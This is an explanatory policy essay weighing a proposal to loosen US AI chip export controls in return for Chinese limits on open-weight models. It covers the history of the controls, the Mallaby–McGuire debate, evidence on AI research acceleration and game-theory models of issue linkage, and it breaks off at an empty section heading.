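# Trading chip export controls for an AI safety agreement with China: the argument for linkage and its critics

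## What would the United States give, and what would China promise?

In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would loosen its controls on exporting the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. In exchange, China would commit to measures that keep dangerous AI away from criminals, terrorists and rogue states, an aim known as AI non-proliferation. Since October 2022 these exports have required a licence, which the US government often refuses. In The New York Times on 13 April 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, proposed scrapping the chip controls in exchange for Chinese collaboration on non-proliferation. He had supported the controls in a long essay for The Washington Post in January 2023.

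In an interview the following month, The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk* (2026), Mallaby described a more cautious American offer than the word "scrap" suggests. He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he accepts that they might stay in place while talks begin. He would offer to remove or loosen them as a "sweetener" if a deal needed one.

China would make two main promises. Its government would review powerful models before release and control how companies release them, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Chinese companies would also stop publishing their most capable models in a form that anyone can download. Mallaby thinks Beijing will quite likely restrict the most dangerous models at home anyway, to protect its own networks. That makes limiting their spread abroad the harder part of the promise. China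 might restrict a model with strong hacking abilities at home and still let open versions circulate abroad, where the damage would be to Western systems.

The same rules would bind American companies, so the United States would be giving something besides chips. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), Mallaby debated Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council and disagrees with him about the controls. McGuire agreed that Washington should get serious about limiting openly downloadable models, but warned that such limits raise free-speech questions under the US Constitution and would meet resistance from companies with a large stake in open models.

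Mallaby's plan would bring in other countries only after the United States and China agree. He expects the others to accept the agreement because none of them has an independent supply of chips, data centres and models. His template is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let states without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they did not build a bomb. Similarly, under his plan any country could have AI, provided it did not release dangerous models openly.

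### Chips, compute and open weights

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does its tasks well, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Running the finished model for users also takes a great deal. AI chips perform many of these calculations at once, and a data centre links thousands of chips to work as one machine. People in the field call this computing capacity "compute". Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them.

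McGuire recalled on the podcast that in 2021 and 2022, the Biden administration officials who wrote the controls worked from the theory that models would keep improving as developers put more compute into them, a pattern researchers call the scaling laws. If the theory held, a government that could ration chips could also hold back a rival's AI. Some of McGuire's colleagues were certain of the theory. McGuire considered it only a strong possibility, but judged that the policy would be worthwhile either way.

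Washington's authority over a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to a Chinese buyer rests on the equipment used to make it. Five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. McGuire argues that nobody can design American technology out of this supply chain, because its firms depend so heavily on one another. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law treats a chip made with such equipment as subject to American licensing, wherever the factory is and whoever designed the chip. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei off from TSMC. The Biden administration applied it to all of China, though only for certain types of chip.

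China's promise would concern open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, and customers reach the models over the internet, so the companies can watch for abuse and close accounts. Mallaby cites a cyberattack in Mexico in which the attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and both companies shut off their access. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so a promise about them would be worth little unless it came from Beijing.

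### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the original rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, and it restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. A year later, the bureau issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, this update put more technologies on the control lists and changed the performance thresholds above which a chip needs a licence. Another update, in December 2024, extended the foreign direct product rule.

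On 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a much wider rule, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and it put a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It stayed on the books, unenforced, for another year and a half.

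US policy on chip sales to China itself changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had been selling Chinese customers the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the Biden-era limits. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April and reversed the decision in July. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August the administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales on condition that they pay 15 percent of the revenue to the US Treasury; the president had first asked for 20 percent. In December the administration agreed to sales of the H200, a chip far stronger than the H20 and, by McGuire's account, well beyond anything the Biden administration had been willing to allow.

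The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, kept the licence requirement for the H200 and similar chips but changed how officials review applications. Instead of starting from a presumption of denial, they now decide case by case, subject to conditions. This matters for any later bargain because an administration can loosen or tighten much of the control over chips through licensing decisions, without rewriting the list of what needs a licence. The looser policy has so far had little effect. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, none of them had bought a single H200 by mid-May 2026, because Beijing objected. In November the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence.

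Two routes around the controls run through third countries. One is to ship chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. The rules already closed this route on paper, and in June 2026 the bureau confirmed that dropping the Diffusion Rule had not reopened it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) sets out the position: an advanced chip needs a licence for any destination outside the United States if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China. ("D:5" is the bureau's label for the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.)

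The other route is remote access, in which a Chinese developer rents computing power in someone else's data centre instead of owning chips. This was legal when McGuire and Mallaby recorded their debate in the spring of 2026. McGuire said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could train its next model entirely on the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Mallaby replied that this gap in the export controls was bigger than the part that worked.

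The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November. It took effect on publication, on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the government still takes comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

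The central provision now requires anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre abroad that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across all data centres that operate as a linked whole. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. One H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

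Officials will also review these applications case by case, so the rule stops short of a ban. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

Other parts of the rule deal with diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced design falls outside the controls, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

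The United States has been adding to its chip controls for four years, so "loosening" them could mean several different concessions. Washington could approve chips better than the H200. It could relax the controls on chipmaking equipment, which McGuire calls the foundation of the whole regime. That would help China make its own chips and need American ones less. Or it could let Chinese companies rent more compute abroad, which would be the easiest concession to withdraw, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer but nobody can switch off a chip already in China. Mallaby does not choose among these options in the interview. The president would not make the choice alone, since Congress is also working on export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) noted that a House committee advanced a range of export control bills in April 2026, and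 that the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of American chips, was making its way through Congress.

### Four uses for the same controls

The idea that AI exports could win concessions predates Mallaby's essay. In a December 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sam Winter-Levy distinguished three strategies for US AI exports. The United States could hold the technology back, spread it as widely as possible, or pursue a "strategy of leverage" and make access depend on what the other side does in return. Mallaby proposes a strategy of leverage with China itself as the customer.

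People who agree that the export controls are relevant to AI safety disagree about what to do with them, and readers often confuse four of the positions they hold.

For Mallaby the controls are a payment. The United States loosens them, and China promises to help stop dangerous AI from spreading.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib treat chip export controls as a threat. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to throttle China's AI development unless Beijing agrees to limits on both countries.

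In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues for tightening the controls before bargaining. He would keep any dialogue narrow for now and apply "maximum pressure", because he thinks Beijing will not negotiate in good faith until its calculations change.

Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and the technology-policy writers Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander would keep chips out of the safety talks. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* suggests that such talks could begin with the two governments exchanging information about AI risks and ways of assessing them, with no expectation of an agreement at that stage.

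The second and third positions are the easiest to confuse, since both involve tighter controls. Goldstein and Salib would threaten controls that China could avoid by agreeing to terms, and if the threat works, the United States never has to impose them. McGuire would tighten controls whatever China offered in the near term, because he values a wide American lead for its own sake as well as for the bargaining position it brings. He does not oppose talks, however, and told Mallaby, "No one's saying we shouldn't talk with the Chinese about these issues."

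The proposals also differ in what China would promise. Goldstein and Salib want a pacing deal, which would limit how fast AI capabilities grow in both countries. When The Wire China's interviewer asked Mallaby whether an agreement would give AI companies room to slow down, he instead described government review of models before release. China could keep every promise on his list and still build more powerful AI as fast as its chips allowed, and it would have more chips to use.

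## Does stopping the spread of dangerous AI matter more than staying ahead of China?

When Mallaby backed the chip controls in January 2023, he thought they might keep China out of frontier AI and give the United States a big lead. By the spring of 2026 he had concluded that they had done neither. He told The Wire China that Chinese labs were about six months behind and that he was no longer sure the controls had an upside. A trip to four Chinese cities in March also made him more hopeful about Beijing as a partner. In about 30 conversations over eight days, people raised AI safety without his prompting, although the translator of his book warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating.

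He holds the new position tentatively. He is unwilling to drop the controls unilaterally and calls the question finely balanced. In June 2026, in a conversation the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he added that he is happy for American power to exceed Chinese power but worries more about proliferation.

Put together from his interviews, the argument runs as follows:

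1. AI creates two separate threats. A rival state may use it against the United States, and so may criminals, terrorists and rogue states.
2. Deterrence can contain a rival state, but it can't contain the other attackers.
3. Open-weight models reach everyone, attackers included, and nobody can recall them.
4. China is a main source of the strongest open-weight models.
5. A lead of a few months over China is worth little.
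6. So China's help in keeping dangerous models closed is worth more than those few months.

### Two threats and the limits of deterrence

McGuire accepts that both threats exist, and writes that a non-state group with an AI-designed biological weapon could do catastrophic harm to both countries. He and Mallaby rank the threats differently, but both could be right because they use different standards. Mallaby thinks attacks by criminals and terrorists are more likely, and points out that the hack in Mexico has already happened. McGuire considers the size of the threat, and expects that Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest threat to American security.

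Mallaby bases his confidence in deterrence on the Cold War. Each superpower could destroy the other, so neither attacked, and a separate non-proliferation regime aimed to keep the weapons from other countries. He suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, because the United States, the only country to have dropped atomic bombs, did so while it had a monopoly. But one war is weak evidence that parity is safer, and the United States did not use the bomb again even though its monopoly lasted another four years, until 1949.

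Nuclear deterrence held because each side could still retaliate after a first strike. Nothing guarantees the same with AI, since a better model might help one side disable the other's systems before it could respond. In his debate with Mallaby for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire said that whoever has the better AI will have the advantage in both cyberattack and cyberdefence. He also said China was already fighting the United States in cyberspace and through intelligence operations, at a level short of war. American nuclear weapons haven't prevented this. Deterrence may well prevent an open AI-assisted attack on, say, the American power grid, but it does much less to prevent espionage and sabotage, and a lead in AI has some value against those.

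Deterrence fails against terrorists with no territory to retaliate against and criminals whom nobody can identify. Rogue states don't fit well in Mallaby's second group, because they have governments and territory to lose.

### Why open weights are different

A case from June 2026 shows how much control a government has over a closed model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. This was possible only because the weights were on company servers.

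Mallaby's main worry is an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that alarmed Washington in April 2026. In June he estimated that Chinese labs were eight months behind and expected them, if they continued as they were, to publish the weights of a similar model. Counting eight months from April puts that release at the end of 2026. He argued that even if the gap grew to 12 or 15 months, the open version would still arrive fairly soon.

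The strongest part of his case is that what a terrorist can do with a model depends on how capable the model is, not on how far it trails the best American one. If American labs doubled their lead by speeding up while Chinese labs carried on at the same pace, the dangerous open model would still come out on the same day.

A longer lag does help defenders, though, because software companies can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before an open model of the same strength exists. It helps less against disease, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can.

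Closing Chinese models would also only delay the spread of dangerous AI. McGuire pointed out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a small model on a personal computer might eventually do the things people fear. Many more developers could then release such a model, and most would be outside any agreement between a few large American and Chinese labs.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who knows the nuclear treaties well, raised another objection with Mallaby. A nuclear weapon looks fundamentally different from a civilian reactor, but the same AI model can serve harmless and harmful purposes, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty forbids. Under Mallaby's plan, officials would test a model before release and block it if it gave useful help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. This partly answers the objection by replacing a list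 of forbidden uses with a test of abilities, but the two governments would still have to agree on the tests and the pass mark.

Nobody in this debate disputes that China is the main source of open models. McGuire agrees that the best ones come from there but adds that this could change. The chief executive of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that the company might not be able to keep its models open for much longer, so the change might come without a treaty.

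### McGuire's answer

McGuire accepts Mallaby's claim that the best open models are Chinese but draws the opposite conclusion from it. In McGuire's view, the most direct way to hold back open models is to hold back Chinese labs. The controls already do this, and selling China more chips would undo it.

Mallaby had argued that the Biden administration had to choose in 2022 between cutting China off from chips and seeking its help in keeping AI from terrorists, and that officials chose to treat China as the threat. McGuire replied that they had considered joint management of the technology and rejected it as "profoundly more risky" than a world with a significant American advantage. They believed the United States could win and keep such an advantage, and they did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. They also assumed that each government would use AI to advance its own vision of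 the world, so a China with equal AI would remain an adversary and become a stronger one.

McGuire also asked how the United States would make China keep its side of the bargain if it traded away its lead in compute and fell behind. China has more people, energy and data, and may be quicker to put AI to use, but the United States is clearly ahead in compute. He thinks concessions are unnecessary in any case, because no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build. The two countries could act on that shared interest while competing fiercely over everything else.

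Holding back Chinese labs may, for a while, be a good substitute for an agreement with them. The controls are useful even if they only delay the day when a Chinese lab can publish something truly dangerous. But McGuire himself said that in 2025 a lab could still build a fairly good model with relatively few chips. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the controls have slowed China's efforts to catch up and are "only postponing the inevitable".

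The same article argues that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods. If so, the controls also undermine non-proliferation in a way McGuire does not consider, because anyone who copies these methods needs less hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, however, finds no strong evidence in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 models that Chinese labs use compute more efficiently than American ones. The delay therefore looks real, but its length is uncertain. It helps against terrorists only if governments and companies use the time to strengthen their defences or agree on rules.

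### Does a lead of months decide anything?

Some supporters of the controls have thought that a short lead could be decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this belief to the idea, popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT appeared, that human-level AI would come soon and suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which a model writes the code for a better model, which writes the code for the next. The head of one major American lab told Mallaby that leaks in the controls didn't matter, because the United States had to slow China for only three or four years and then the race would be over. McGuire says the officials who wrote the controls wanted as large a lead as possible whether or not recursive self-improvement happened.

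Mallaby calls the belief the "singularity delusion". A model creates value only once someone puts it to work, and doing so takes time. A law firm that wants to use AI on its cases has to get its clients' consent, protect their data and settle who is liable for mistakes. A country that wants AI throughout its economy has to build data centres and a power supply. He therefore thinks a gap of three to six months between the two countries' best models matters less than how quickly each country applies AI. He was impressed by Huawei, whose AI cameras inspect the undersides of the trains between Shanghai and Beijing. Astral Codex Ten also thinks China is most likely to dominate in applications.

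McGuire uses the same point against him, arguing that if China is faster at applying AI, the United States needs better models just to keep up. He says no advantage in deployment could make up for an American lead of 18 to 24 months in models.

Mallaby's argument about deployment is also hard to reconcile with his fear of open-weight models. Hackers don't need their victims' consent or a liability agreement. If criminals could do enormous damage with Mythos soon after downloading it, an intelligence agency could use a similar model just as quickly. Slow deployment is therefore a good reason to discount a short lead in commerce, but not in cyberattack.

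Deployment is also quick in AI research, because the lab that builds a model can use it the same day, on its own servers and with its own staff. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

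The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

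Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also compute for experiments. Cotra assumes, as a simple model, that the two matter equally:

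research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but if it's roughly right, each improvement in the models now contributes a lot to the next.

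This means that a lag of eight months could contain twice as much progress as it used to. That holds only if Chinese labs don't speed up too, but they have their own AI assistants and can copy some of the gains through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. McGuire therefore expects self-improvement to widen the gap, but he also expects China to keep progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is visible only when one counts the models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released. Comparisons of public models may therefore understate the American lead, and Chinese labs can't distil the unreleased models because they have no way to query them.

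OpenAI supplied a different kind of evidence in November, when Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

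This need not mean that AI is speeding up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 put two years of delayed research into use at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects catching up and will end. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss data are good evidence that progress has not stalled, but METR's study of Anthropic better supports the claim that a month's lead is worth more than it used to be.

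### What an eight-month lag amounts to

McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months and that China is eight months behind. Eight months is two doublings, so the best American models would be four times as capable as the best Chinese ones.

McGuire doesn't name the measure behind his figure, but the figure is close to the recent trend in METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, and recent growth has been about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The table shows how much depends on the doubling time.

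| China's lag | Factor if capability doubles every 7 months | Factor if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 |

The bottom two rows show why McGuire wants tighter controls. He believes they could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, which would be a far greater advantage than the present one if the doubling time is four months. If help from AI cut the doubling time to two months, the factor for any given lag would be squared, and today's eight-month lead would amount to a factor of 16 rather than 4.

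These numbers are less meaningful than they look. If the measure is task length, a factor of four means that American models can handle tasks four times as long, not that the United States is four times as powerful or that its hackers will find four times as many flaws. The calculation leaves out deployment and the number of copies of a model each country has the compute to run, which may matter as much as how good each copy is. It also assumes that both countries improve at the same rate, so that the lag in months stays fixed. The ratio doesn't matter for terrorism, since an attacker needs only a model that is good enough. The underlying measurements are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

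### The argument from a plateau

Another argument for loosening the controls is that superintelligence may not be close. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) begins with a point from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman, that how strict the controls should be depends largely on whether AI is heading quickly for superintelligence or about to level off. If superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it, delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. But the article argues that progress has plateaued, because scaling has "hit a wall" and the leading models have become commodities that differ mainly in price and convenience. On this view, strict controls would shut American companies out of the high end of the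 world's largest chip market and protect very little.

Progress in 2026 has made that premise out of date. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses OpenAI's loss data to argue that pre-training is still producing gains, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving faster in 2026 than before. Without a plateau, the article's own reasoning supports keeping the controls. Its commercial arguments still hold, but it treated them as decisive only if superintelligence was far off.

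Mallaby's case depends, if anything, on AI progress continuing rather than reaching a plateau, because open-weight models become frightening only if they keep getting better. Rapid progress makes the American lead more valuable and the spread of dangerous models more harmful, so it doesn't settle whether he or McGuire is right.

### When the two aims conflict

In several situations, the United States can pursue both goals. It can regulate its own open-weight models and talk to Beijing about biological weapons while keeping every chip control in place. McGuire recalled that during the Cold War, Washington quietly cooperated with Moscow on the coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from arming a nuclear weapon. As long as Chinese labs lack the compute to build a dangerous model, tighter controls serve both goals by protecting the US lead and delaying that danger.

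A limited sale might also be compatible with both aims. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes that export rules should keep America ahead in total compute, rather than keep China's chips a generation behind, as the present rules try to do. Washington could then offer a limited number of good chips in return for promises on open weights, and America would still have far more compute than China.

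The two goals conflict once Chinese labs have enough compute to train a dangerous model. More controls could still lengthen the American lead, but only Beijing could prevent the model's release. If Beijing would do so only in exchange for enough chips to endanger that lead, Washington would have to decide whether it feared the release or the loss of its lead more. Mallaby would accept such a trade, at least if Beijing's demands were modest, but McGuire would not.

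American rules on open weights could bring the goals of stopping the spread of dangerous AI and staying ahead of China into conflict, even without any chip sales. If Washington banned powerful open models at home and China kept publishing them, American developers would lose ground and attackers would still get the weights. Mallaby wants a joint agreement because he sees no point in the United States restraining itself alone.

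The lead is also a safeguard in case any agreement fails. Mallaby reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would like a safety deal that includes China, but that he and other Western lab leaders see staying ahead as the second-best outcome if no deal is possible. Selling chips to China would weaken that safeguard. If Beijing then broke its promise, Chinese labs would be closer to the frontier and would be publishing stronger open models than before.

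## When does tying two issues together make a deal possible?

Mallaby would have Washington and Beijing negotiate over chips and open-weight models in one bargain, a tactic that political scientists call linkage. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines it as making a state's conduct on one issue depend on what another state does on a different issue.

A government can use linkage to exert power or to trade. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised cases were attempts to exert power, in which a country that dominated one field tried to extend its influence into another. President Nixon did this when he linked the return of Okinawa to Japan with Japanese limits on textile exports. They added a second rationale from the economics of exchange. Two people trade when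 each prefers what the other has, and governments can trade concessions in the same way. Each government loses less by giving way on one issue than it gains on the other.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue can create or widen a "zone of possible agreement", meaning a set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also narrow or destroy that zone. Larger packages also take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the early writers on linkage stressed these transaction costs.

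The best statistical evidence that linkage works comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work*, Poast (2012) combined a database of alliance treaties with data he collected on failed negotiations, which lists of treaties leave out. He compared talks in which one side offered a trade concession with similar talks in which nobody did, and found that such offers substantially raised the chance of agreement between 1860 and 1945. This is encouraging for linkage in general, but only weak support for trading chips for safety, because chips would strengthen a rival rather than a future ally. Governments may also have offered trade mainly where they already expected to succeed, and the comparison can't fully rule that out.

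### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Zero represents the present situation, and a positive number means a government is better off than it is now.

Suppose the United States would gain 6 and China would lose 2 if China restricted its dangerous open-weight releases. If the United States loosened its chip controls, it would lose 4 and China would gain 5. Neither government would act alone, because it would lose something and get nothing back. If both acted, the United States would gain 6 − 4 = 2 and China would gain 5 − 2 = 3.

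Changing a single number can ruin the deal:

| Case | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Both accept |
| Loosening costs the US 7 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | The US refuses |
| The chips are worth only 1 to China | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | China refuses |
| China gains 1 by restricting releases | 2 with the deal, 6 without | 6 with the deal, 1 without | The chips buy nothing |

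Even if the United States loses 7 by loosening the controls, a third issue might make a deal possible. If China added a trade concession worth 2 to the United States and lost 1 by making it, the United States would gain 1 overall and China would gain 2. When the chips are worth only 1 to China, Washington would likewise have to find something else that Beijing wants.

The last row is the most awkward for Mallaby's argument. If China is better off restricting its models anyway, it will do so without a deal and the United States will get the full 6. McGuire's argument that concessions are unnecessary comes close to this case. But Beijing would have a strong reason to hide its true preference, since it gets the chips only if it seems reluctant. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the same difficulty between states that may go to war. Each state knows more about its own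 resolve than the other does and has an incentive to misrepresent it. If a government risks nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing by asking.

Washington would therefore have to guess the probability, q, that China would restrict its models anyway. Offering the chips gives the United States a payoff of 2 in either case. Withholding them gives it 6 with probability q and otherwise nothing, an average of 6q. With these numbers, the offer is worth making only if q is below one third. Washington could also wait to see what China did, but by then the models might be public.

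Linkage can also prevent an agreement that was otherwise possible. Suppose exchanging information about AI risks would be worth 1 to each country, but loosening the chip controls would leave the United States worse off by 4. If Beijing insisted on both together, the United States would lose 3 on the package and reject it, and both countries would lose the exchange of information. This is a good reason to keep chips out of early safety talks, as Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander would.

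### The commitment problem

With the original numbers, both countries gain, but only if both keep their word. If the United States loosens the controls first, China has 5 and would drop to 3 by restricting its models, so it restricts nothing and the United States is left with −4. If China restricts its models first, the United States has 6 and would drop to 2 by loosening the controls, so it leaves them in place and China is left with −2. Both governments can foresee this, so neither goes first and both stay at zero.

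This is a commitment problem, which can arise even if neither government is malicious. Fearon stresses that two states can understand each other's motives perfectly and still fail to agree, because the situation gives one of them a reason to break its word later.

Companies face the same problem, but courts can enforce their promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a classic of bargaining theory first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) points out that a corporation's legal "right" to be sued gives it the power to make a promise. Nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be sued. No court can give Washington or Beijing that power. They also can't exchange their concessions all at once, because a shipment of chips arrives on a particular day, while China would have to keep withholding dangerous models for as long as the deal lasted.

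### Splitting the deal into rounds

Schelling suggests dividing a large exchange into small ones. He imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other without ever risking more than one instalment.

Suppose the United States and China trade in repeated rounds, each a fifth of the size of the original deal. In each round, China's restrictions benefit the United States by 1.2 and harm China by 0.4. A batch of chips benefits China by 1 and harms the United States by 0.8. The United States therefore has a net gain of 0.4 a round, and China has a net gain of 0.6. If either side cheats, all further trade stops.

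Each government has to weigh future rounds against the present one. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to a gain in the next round. A gain two rounds away then has a weight of d², and so on. For China, keeping the deal is worth

0.6 + 0.6d + 0.6d² + … = 0.6 / (1 − d)

If China takes the chips and restricts nothing, it gets 1 now and nothing later. So it complies if 0.6 / (1 − d) is at least 1, which requires d to be at least 0.4. If the United States benefits from China's restrictions but withholds the chips, it gets 1.2 now and nothing later. So it complies if 0.4 / (1 − d) is at least 1.2, which requires d to be at least two thirds.

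With these numbers, the United States has more reason than China to cheat, because it gains less from each honest round and more from cheating. The weight d must also reflect the chance that the next round happens. If the United States valued the next round at 90 percent of the present one but saw only a 70 percent chance of it happening, d would be 0.63, too low to keep it from cheating.

The size of the rounds doesn't affect these thresholds. With full-sized rounds, China would comply if 3 / (1 − d) were at least 5, which again requires d to be at least 0.4. Smaller rounds help because, if the United States goes first, it risks losing only 0.8 instead of 4. Small exchanges can also follow one another quickly, which makes the next one count for more.

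The rounds must also have no known end. If both sides knew that the fifth round was the last, neither would have a reason to comply in it. Complying in the fourth round could not change that, so neither would have a reason to comply in the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A government that cares too little about the next batch of chips might still comply if it had something else to lose. Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* extends the theory of repeated bargaining to cases where a breach on one issue brings punishment on another. Suppose that cheating over chips would also end a separate arrangement that gives the United States 0.4 a round. Complying would then bring 0.8 a round and cheating would bring 1.6 once, so the American threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. But a dispute over chips could then end an arrangement that was working well.

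### Why durable chips weaken the result

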